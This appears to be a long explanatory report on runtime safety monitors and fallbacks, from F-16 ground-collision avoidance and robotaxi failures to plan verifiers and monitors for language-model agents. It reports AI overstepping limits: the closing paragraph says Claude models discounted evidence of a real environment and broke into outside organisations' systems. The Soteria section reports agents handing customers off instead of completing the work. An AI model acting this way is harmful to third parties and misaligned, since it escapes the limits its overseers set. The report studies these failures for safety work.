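If a test has a 5% chance of accepting each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 is 92%. A planner can cause this without malice, just by continuing to submit proposals. If the test makes the same errors on every proposal, trying again adds no risk, but designers would have to show this. Synergistic Simplex asks its primary controller for another proposal after a rejection, so a design like this needs a test whose risk of error doesn't grow with repeated proposals.

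Wan and colleagues prove that the safety case survives any change of primary controller if three conditions hold:

- The module calculates a set of permitted actions that, with high probability, contains no unsafe action at all.
- The primary controller can act only by choosing from this set. If it proposes anything else, the backup takes over.
- Engineers have proved in advance that the backup and the permitted actions keep the machine within its rules, apart from a small known risk.

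The probability in the first condition has to apply to the whole set, because a bad enough primary controller would pick the one unsafe action in it. The second condition also rules out less obvious shortcuts, such as having the module skip the check whenever the primary reports high confidence. A faulty controller could then avoid every check by always reporting high confidence.

The car can meet the first condition by calculating a range of positions it could be in. Suppose its speed is 3 metres per second, and its sensors place it between 7.7 and 8.3 metres from the wall. The module permits only accelerations that would be safe at 7.7 metres, up to about 0.97 m/s². If the car really is within that range, every permitted action is safe however many proposals the primary makes, so the only statistical risk is that the range is wrong.

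The chance that a range is wrong grows with the number of measurements and decisions. If a machine's state has 13 independent measurements, each with a 95% chance of being within its range, the chance that they all are is only 51%. A car that makes two decisions per second makes 7,200 in an hour. If the range has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each decision, the chance of at least one error in that hour could be as high as 72%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend ranges that are reliable for the whole journey. The chance of breaking a rule is then at most the chance that the range is ever wrong during the journey plus the known risk in the advance proof.

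### When the sensors cannot tell

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such check can achieve. Consider two cars at 8 metres from the wall, both moving at 3 metres per second. One has good brakes and can safely accelerate for half a second, while the other has weak brakes and cannot. Let α be the chance that the module permits the acceleration for the car with weak brakes, and β the chance that it refuses it for the car with good ones. Then

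α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where δ measures how well the sensor data can distinguish the two cars, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The module has only this data, so its chance of permitting the acceleration can differ between the cars by at most δ. It permits the acceleration with probability α for one car and 1 − β for the other, which gives the inequality.

Before a car with weak brakes and a car with good brakes have braked, their sensor data may be the same, so δ is 0. If the module permits the acceleration for at most 1% of cars with weak brakes, it must also refuse at least 99% of cars with good brakes. If a short braking test raises δ to 0.9, the module may need to refuse only 9% of cars with good brakes. More computing power or a better primary controller would not reduce the refusals in this way, because neither provides information about the brakes.

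A machine can still be safe when δ is 0. Its engineers can rule out weak brakes in advance, for example by inspecting them before each journey. Alternatively, the module can restrict the machine to actions that are safe with either kind of brakes, as it does with a robust safe set. If no action is, it can hand control to the backup, provided the backup works with both kinds.

### Unfamiliar inputs

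Many machines use a neural network to estimate their state from camera images. Engineers can measure how wrong a distance sensor is likely to be, but bounding a network's errors is much harder when the image is unlike anything in its training data.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the monitors for such networks into three groups. Its example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

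An operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is in conditions for which its designers built the system. If they excluded thick fog, for instance, a visibility sensor can detect it without any image analysis. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for images that differ from the training data, such as a runway with unusual markings on a clear day. It might compress and reconstruct the image, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. An out-of-model-scope monitor is meant to predict whether the network will make a mistake, whether or not the image is familiar. It can examine activity inside the network or check the output for oddities, such as a runway that disappears from one image to the next.

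Predicting mistakes is closest to what safety requires, because unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. Dario and colleagues cite work by Guerin and others showing that a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. The network's own confidence is not a reliable guide either, since it is often high when the network is wrong. Most existing detectors were designed for networks that label a whole image, and far fewer for networks that locate an object such as a runway.

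Even a good detector can raise too many false alarms. Suppose the network makes a serious error on 1 image in 1,000, and the detector flags 95% of the errors but also 5% of the other images. Only about 2% of its alarms would be for real errors. At 10 images per second, it would raise an alarm about every two seconds. The aircraft could not abandon its landing each time, so the system would have to wait for several alarms in a row or check the result against another sensor, and either could delay the response to a real error.

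Some changes, such as dirt building up on a lens, are too gradual to show up in any single image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, therefore recommends looking for shifts across many inputs as well as for single unusual ones. According to the review, engineers who detect such a shift may have to retrain both the network and its detector and revise the safety case. The guarantee that Wan and colleagues proved lets engineers replace the primary controller freely, but they still need a new safety argument if they replace a network that estimates the machine's state for the decision module, because that network is part of the trusted side.

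## What has happened when monitors and fallbacks were deployed?

Since late 2014, American F-16 fighters have flown with a runtime assurance system whose primary controller is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and hands back control. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA. Its page *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force figures that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes can happen when pilots pass out from high g-forces, become disoriented, or concentrate too hard on a target.

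### How Auto GCAS predicts a crash

Auto GCAS uses a fighter aircraft's position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain to calculate the path it would follow if it began to recover now. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system starts the recovery. It doesn't react to every dive, because pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose and would find such a system useless.

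The recovery on the F-16 always rolls the wings level, then pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the designers preferred a fixed manoeuvre to calculating the best one for each emergency because they could verify it in advance and pilots knew it from training.

The designers measure urgency by the time available, which is the number of seconds left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, with its wings already level. It loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up roughly follows a circle with a radius of 1,020 metres, so the aircraft will lose about another 137 metres before it levels out. At 500 metres above flat ground, the time available is

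(500 − 137)/100 = 3.6 seconds.

At 287 metres it is 1.5 seconds, and at 137 metres it is zero.

To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. The pilots started a hard recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up before then, so a recovery that the system starts after that point does not count as a nuisance.

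The 1995 study measured when pilots wanted to recover, and the aircraft can still recover after that point. Billie Flynn, a test pilot who helped develop the system, instead describes the threshold in Aviation Today (2018) as the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash.

In the example, the system has to act between 287 and 137 metres, so errors in the map, the measured height and the aircraft's response have to fit within 150 metres. In a shallow dive that loses only 20 metres per second, the margin shrinks to 30 metres, and an inaccurate map could cause a needless recovery or a crash. Pilots who fly very low can select a mode with smaller safety buffers, which reduces both interruptions and protection.

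### The rescue of May 2016

The best-known rescue took place over Arizona on 5 May 2016. The student pilot, from an allied country according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots (about 740 kilometres per hour). Hobbs and colleagues report that the turn became a dive and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the low altitude and then commanded the pilot to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times with orders to recover.

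All these warnings required a conscious pilot, but Auto GCAS did not, and it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At first the instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had pulled up. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that they found out after the flight by watching the recording of the student's head-up display. Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

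### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked the system's requirements in a surprising order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions.

The system must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilot can interrupt any recovery. The system stays off during aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre beside the tanker could be disastrous. It also stays off when the aircraft is flying too slowly, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, or a subsystem it relies on has failed. For example, a faulty navigation unit could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

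To avoid interfering, it stays off during landing, and pilots can turn it off altogether.

Each exception leaves a gap in the protection. For example, the system does not help a pilot who passes out while the navigation unit is broken. But Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

### Who counts the rescues?

On 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the latest count from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who said the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company's website gives the same figures. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an earlier count.

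The organisations that count the rescues also developed the system. To count a rescue, they must judge what would have happened without the system. The answer is fairly clear when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but less clear when a distracted pilot might have looked up a second later.

The total also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries. Ground collisions per flying hour, with and without the system, would be a better measure. The project's history shows why flying hours matter. Shapiro describes how the Air Force halted it in the 1990s based on accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had not related accidents to hours flown. When he included them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

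The evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives is strong. Using past accident rates, the Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, and it has already saved more than 10 pilots. The evidence on how often it fails is weaker. In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Even if those tests were representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence.

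Other aircraft are now getting the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Lockheed Martin expects it to protect more than 3,200 of them eventually. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. NASA has also adapted the idea for light aircraft, and *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates how well one such version protects and how often it is a nuisance. Aircraft with less power than a fighter can't always climb over a ridge, so experimental versions for them choose from three or more manoeuvres, including turns.

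### A spacecraft that diagnosed its own faults

Auto GCAS detects one hazard and has one response. In May 1999, NASA tested a far more general system, Remote Agent, which took command of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, planned its activities, and monitored their execution.

Remote Agent had three parts. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule. An executive carried out the schedule by breaking each step into commands. A diagnosis program called Livingstone had a model of how each component behaved when it worked and in each of the ways it could fail.

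Livingstone compared the sensor readings with the model's predictions. If they disagreed, it searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain all the readings. Suppose a switch should be on and its sensor reads "off", but the device it powers is working normally. A broken sensor would explain both observations and a broken switch would not, so Livingstone would diagnose a sensor fault and the plan could continue. When a fault was real, the executive tried to repair it. If that failed, the planner made a new plan from the spacecraft's current state.

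The spacecraft was healthy, so the team simulated four faults:

- The camera's power switch was stuck on. Repeated commands failed to turn it off, and the planner made a new plan that allowed for this.
- An electronics unit stopped responding. Remote Agent reset it, and it worked again.
- A sensor gave a false reading for a power switch. Remote Agent identified the sensor as the problem and ignored it.
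- A thruster was stuck closed. Remote Agent changed to a way of steering that didn't need it.

The experiment also had an unplanned fault. On 18 May, the day after it began, the ion engine kept running when Remote Agent should have shut it down. Two parallel tasks in the executive happened to run in an order that left each waiting for the other. Livingstone could not diagnose this deadlock because its model described the spacecraft's hardware, not Remote Agent's own program. Engineers on Earth noticed the problem and ended the run. On 21 May they started a shorter run that included the last three simulated faults, and Remote Agent handled them all.

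The order that caused the deadlock had never come up in extensive ground tests. Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund and other NASA researchers had used model checking to find an error of the same type in another part of the program.

Remote Agent showed that diagnosis and replanning could work on a real spacecraft. But the team chose the four faults, and Livingstone's model covered all of them, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the system would have handled a hardware fault missing from the model.

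### Flight protection that caused a dive

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down. It recovered, then pitched down again less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many had not been wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

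The A330 was in no danger before its flight computers automatically lowered the nose. They do this to prevent a stall, which happens when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air becomes too large. Three separate units supply measurements of this angle, and one began to send brief false values without marking them as invalid. Some of these values were above 50 degrees, while the true angle was about 2 degrees.

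The computers guarded against this by comparing the three units. If one suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used the last good values for 1.2 seconds, because the designers assumed that a false value would be gone by then. This worked for a single false value and for most series of them. But if a second false value arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. When this happened, they calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on the control stick, at first without effect.

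Auto GCAS handles this kind of situation by staying off when a supporting subsystem has failed. But that helps only if something detects the failure, and here the faulty unit was still labelling its data as valid. The other two units had correct data throughout, so a better comparison of the three would have been enough, and Airbus changed the program accordingly.

The Bureau knew of no other dive caused by this design limitation in more than 28 million flight hours by A330s and the closely related A340s. The accident is a reason to keep the protection but test it against strange patterns of false data.

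### A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 kilometres per hour) before stopping again.

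Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car that stays in its lane can cause another crash. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the car pulled over in this case because its collision detection system wrongly classified the impact as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to leave the traffic lane. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed where it was.

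The response therefore depended on the assumption that nobody was in front of the car or beneath it. But according to the technical investigation that Cruise commissioned, a camera on the car's left side recorded the woman's legs. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them as part of a person. California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers three weeks later, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond to collisions.

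### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff before moving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer, which made the congestion worse.

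The assumption that somebody would always answer quickly had held in smaller power cuts, when fewer cars sent requests at once, but it failed in this one. Suppose the staff can answer two requests a minute and normally receive one. If a power cut raises the number received to five a minute, 60 requests will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car will wait half an hour. Each request may be a reasonable precaution, but too many at once make the fallback fail.

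*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, reports that 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops, which leaves up to 64 after which somebody had to come and move it.

One of the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the road at the substation fire, and firefighters had to move it before more units could get through. The same event overloaded Waymo's hotline, which was also part of the fallback. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

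The city reported 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. It is also unclear how many of the cars really needed help, because Waymo says in its filing that it can't always determine this without an expert review of each stop.

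Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests to remote staff. The company apologised at a hearing in March 2026 but declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Outsiders would need that number to judge whether the fallback could cope with the next emergency.

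### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

A few months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads across Wuhan, China, this time without a power cut. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) puts the number at 100 or more. The police reported no injuries, but some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but many passengers were afraid to step out into moving traffic. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles had run into the back of some of the stopped cars.

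Baidu had still not published the cause five months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The most likely explanation is a lost connection. A police officer told Financial News (2026) that the signals to about 100 cars had failed at the same time. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with the company's computers, which triggered their programmed "minimal-risk" response of stopping on the spot.

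If that is right, the cars detected a real fault and carried out the fallback as designed. The false assumption was that stopping on the spot would carry little risk. Zhu argues that the cars should have been able to pull over first. One passenger's car did leave the main carriageway, but only after the car's emergency call system had responded.

In response, China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in the suburbs. A draft national safety standard would require a car to handle the situation safely by itself when its connection or remote assistance fails.

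### When is stopping safe?

The four failures had different causes, and the safer response was different each time:

| Case | False assumption | What the monitor detected | What the fallback did | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | False readings would not return just as the 1.2 seconds ended | An approaching stall that did not exist | Pushed the nose down | Ignore the unit that disagreed |
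| Cruise | Nobody was beneath the car | A collision, but of the wrong type | Pulled over | Stay still |
| Waymo | Staff would answer quickly | A dark signal and some doubt about crossing | Waited for an answer | Cross as at a four-way stop, or pull over |
| Apollo Go | Stopping in the lane was low-risk | Probably a lost connection | Stopped in the lane | Pull over |

Pulling over was the wrong response for Cruise but apparently the right one for Apollo Go, so neither stopping nor pulling over works as a fallback in every situation. A fallback has its own assumptions, which designers also need to monitor.

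In terms of safe sets, stopping is safe only if the car can stay stopped without breaking a rule, so the rules have to cover more than what the car might hit. A car stopped in the fast lane of a ring road won't hit anything, but other vehicles may run into it, ambulances may need to get past, and passengers may need to get out.

The best response also depends on what still works. A car that has lost its connection but has working cameras and brakes can probably reach the roadside. If it has lost its cameras, braking in its lane may be the best option. After a collision, it should not move until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath it.

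### When many machines fall back at once

Engineers who assess cars one at a time can easily underestimate the effect of a whole fleet stalling, because a single stalled car is a minor problem. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis on the road day and night, and each stops for ten minutes once every 100 hours. If the stops are independent, fewer than two cars are stationary at a time on average, and the chance of 100 at once is practically zero. If one failure a year also stops all 1,000 cars for two hours, it blocks the whole city, but the average figures barely change because it accounts for only about an eighth of the total time that cars spend stopped.

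Waymo's and Apollo Go's cars shared traffic lights, remote staff, and probably a connection, all of which the simple calculation treats as separate. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, made a similar point in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Designers often program such cars to stop and ask for help when uncertain, but in San Francisco more cars did so than Waymo could respond to.

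Some stopped robotaxis in San Francisco also blocked others. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that staff may have to free certain cars before the rest can move. This is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as a separate problem. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise could reveal an overloaded hotline before a real fire. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response.

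### False alarms and the off switch

People may disable a fallback that acts too often. Pilots fiercely resisted Auto GCAS before it entered service, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

This explains why a less sensitive system can save more lives. Suppose one version of Auto GCAS prevents 98% of crashes and never pulls up unnecessarily, so every pilot leaves it on. Another version prevents 99.9% but sometimes pulls up unnecessarily, so a tenth of pilots turn it off. If those pilots are as likely to crash as the others, the more sensitive version prevents only about 90% of crashes (0.9 × 99.9%).

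The designers of Auto GCAS worked on trust as well as on the algorithm. They interviewed and surveyed pilots, showed on the display what the system was doing, and used a manoeuvre that pilots would have chosen themselves. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch also increased trust. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers continued to interview F-16 pilots after the system entered service. The claim about a single false recovery is one pilot's prediction, and does not show how many pilots would turn the system off.

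Designers can also weaken protection to avoid false alarms. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless emergency manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the danger, or the person in the driver's seat time to take over. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds to respond.

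## Do these methods work for plans made by language models?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling software tools, such as a function that looks up a booking or sends an email. If a customer types "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model might write a short prose plan to look up the reservation, cancel it, and refund the fare. A prose plan doesn't come with a list of the facts that each step needs, which STRIPS provided to PLANEX.

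### What a plan in prose leaves out

The airline may forbid cancellation once the passenger has flown part of the trip. The plan above omits this precondition, and the cancellation tool may accept the request anyway. The plan is also vague about effects, such as whether cancelling the flight also cancels the hotel. The language model may not follow its own plan, because it makes a new choice at each step.

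Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, point out that an agent's "program" is scattered across prompts, tools, memory and plans. They name three assumptions from ordinary software checking that no longer hold:

- The program may change while it runs, because an agent can rewrite its memory, its plans or its code.
- A condition may have no definite test. Whether food is rotten, for a cooking agent, depends on the judgement of a fallible model.
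- One run can have several valid logs. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between, and an agent lends a resource to a sub-agent. The run obeys the rule if the log records the release before the sub-agent starts, and breaks it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes.

One remedy is to have a language model translate the prose into a formal planning language, but the translation can be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote grammatically valid planning problems 96.1% of the time. Only 24.8% of its problems meant the same as the original text, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better. A plan checker cannot detect when a translation has changed the meaning, because it tests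 the plan only against the translated problem.

### How Soteria checks a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines validation in advance with monitoring. For each domain, such as airline bookings, a language model drafts formal rules from the company's policy and the descriptions of the tools. People then correct the draft, which took a few hours per domain.

Some of the rules are tool contracts, which set a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its results. The contract for a payment tool, for example, may require that the amount be positive and that the result include a confirmation number. Other rules restrict sequences of calls. One allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after a tool call has confirmed that nobody has flown any part of it.

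The language model writes its plan as a small program with branches. A simplified plan for a cancellation looks like this:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove three properties. The first is that every call satisfies its tool's precondition. Let Σ be everything known at a step, g the condition for taking a branch, and P the precondition of the next tool. Dafny has to prove that

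Σ and g together imply P.

Regression works backwards from the goal, but this check works forwards, adding each tool's postcondition to Σ along the way.

The second property is that the plan can't get stuck. In step 3, "24 or less" and "otherwise" cover every case. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would match neither branch, and Soteria would reject the plan.

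The third property is that no path through the plan breaks a policy rule. Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path and checks it against the rules at the end. Here, the log for the cancellation path contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. Soteria therefore rejects the plan before any tool has run, and the language model receives an error message that identifies the broken rule. In the main experiments, the model could try again up to eight times.

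Long plans are hard to get right, so Soteria also has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the library was available, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

### What happens during execution

The proof covers only runs that follow a fully verified plan, so Soteria has a monitor that checks every call before the tool runs. It tests the precondition, adds the proposed call to the log of real calls, and blocks the call if the longer log would break a rule. If the model tries to cancel straight after looking up the reservation, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. The model can then do the check and try again.

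In the normal mode, the model receives the remaining steps of its plan but may call other tools unless a rule forbids it. For example, it can look up a second reservation the customer asked about. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan.

After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the run, because its proofs hold only if the contracts are true and this result shows that one of them is false. PLANEX would have looked for a true kernel and perhaps repeated the action. The experiments did not include deliberately broken tools, so they did not test Soteria's response.

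If a call times out on the network, the model may retry it. Retrying is reasonable for a lookup but risky for a payment, which may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived.

The monitor can also miss changes in the world, as PLANEX could, because it tests the rules only against a record, in this case the log of calls. The rule about flown flights requires an earlier check but sets no time limit, so if the flight departs between the check and the cancellation, the monitor will still allow the call.

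### How well Soteria worked

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that involve files, documents and terminal commands. They compared it with an agent that had no protection, with NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call, and with two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. "Best other" is the highest percentage among these four alternatives.

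| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best other | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best other | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

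Soteria broke no rules in any test, while every alternative broke some on every benchmark. But He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that Soteria's monitor enforces, so a perfect score shows mainly that the monitor worked as designed. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. Not every violation is harmful, either. An agent that worked out from the dates that nobody had flown would still break the rule if it had not called the required tool.

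The completion rates are more informative. In the retail tasks, Opus completed 53.5% without protection, including those in which it broke a rule, and 90.4% with Soteria. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with 100% when it had a plan. But on Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without protection and only 18.6% with Soteria. Whether Soteria is an improvement there depends on how much the rules matter. For example, one rule requires the agent to read every file back after writing it.

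The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He et al. also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three retries for each plan. Soteria succeeded on an average of 50.8% of tasks, and AgentSpec, a monitor with no plan, on 48.0%. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so Soteria had no clear lead with this model and fewer retries.

Another experiment added Soteria's components one at a time, again on the airline tasks:

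| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans too | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor too | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone made little difference, and the monitor brought the largest gain. But every version with the monitor also had a verified plan, so the experiment can't show how much of that gain depended on having a plan to return to after a block.

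The protection raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from 32 cents to 80, because the model writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

### Safety contracts for robots

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a similar design for robots that checks the command as well as the plan. SafeGate first uses a language model to look for hazards in a command such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The model assesses the task, the surroundings and the person in turn, and lists missing information, such as the daughter's age. SafeGate then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask for more information.

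If SafeGate authorises the command, it compiles a task safety contract from a library of hazards that people have written. The contract has three parts:

- invariants, which must hold in every state;
- guards, which must hold before particular actions;
- abort conditions, which must never become true.

SafeGate simulates the plan step by step against the contract and rejects the command if repeated repairs don't produce a plan that passes. During execution, a monitor checks the contract before and after each action. If it finds a violation, it halts the robot and refuses all further actions, whereas Soteria's agent can try something else after a blocked call. Refusing further actions prevents the planner from overriding the monitor, but it could leave the robot holding a cup of hot coffee next to a child.

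Obi and colleagues tested the decision about commands on 230 tasks:

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP, which uses safety constraints | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard, which uses safety constraints | 74.7% | 39.0% |

With 100 unsafe commands, even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask. It asked about only 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o with a prompt asked about 91.3%. SafeGate also blocked all 30 commands in simulated household scenes, but all 30 were hazardous, so a system that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

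None of these figures measures how well the contracts work during execution. Obi and colleagues tested the monitor on a real robot and call it a useful shield, but they give no numbers. The evidence therefore supports SafeGate as a filter for commands, but there is little evidence of its value as an execution monitor.

### Do agents notice that an assumption has failed?

Soteria's monitor detects broken rules and contradictory results. The language model itself has to detect many other surprises, such as a missing file or a redesigned website.

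Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested how agents respond when an assumption fails. Their program takes a task that an agent can complete, identifies an assumption behind the successful run, changes the environment to make that assumption false, and confirms that the task is still solvable. The agents did substantially worse on the changed tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but did not work out the cause or revise their strategy.

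*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found something similar when the surprise was helpful. In tests where complete solutions were placed in the environments of programming and office tasks, agents consistently found the solutions but rarely used them. PLANEX would have skipped ahead in its plan as soon as its model included the new facts. Language-model agents seem to have more trouble responding to an observation than making it.

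Anthropic describes real incidents of this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During security tests, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them access to the real internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside organisations' systems.

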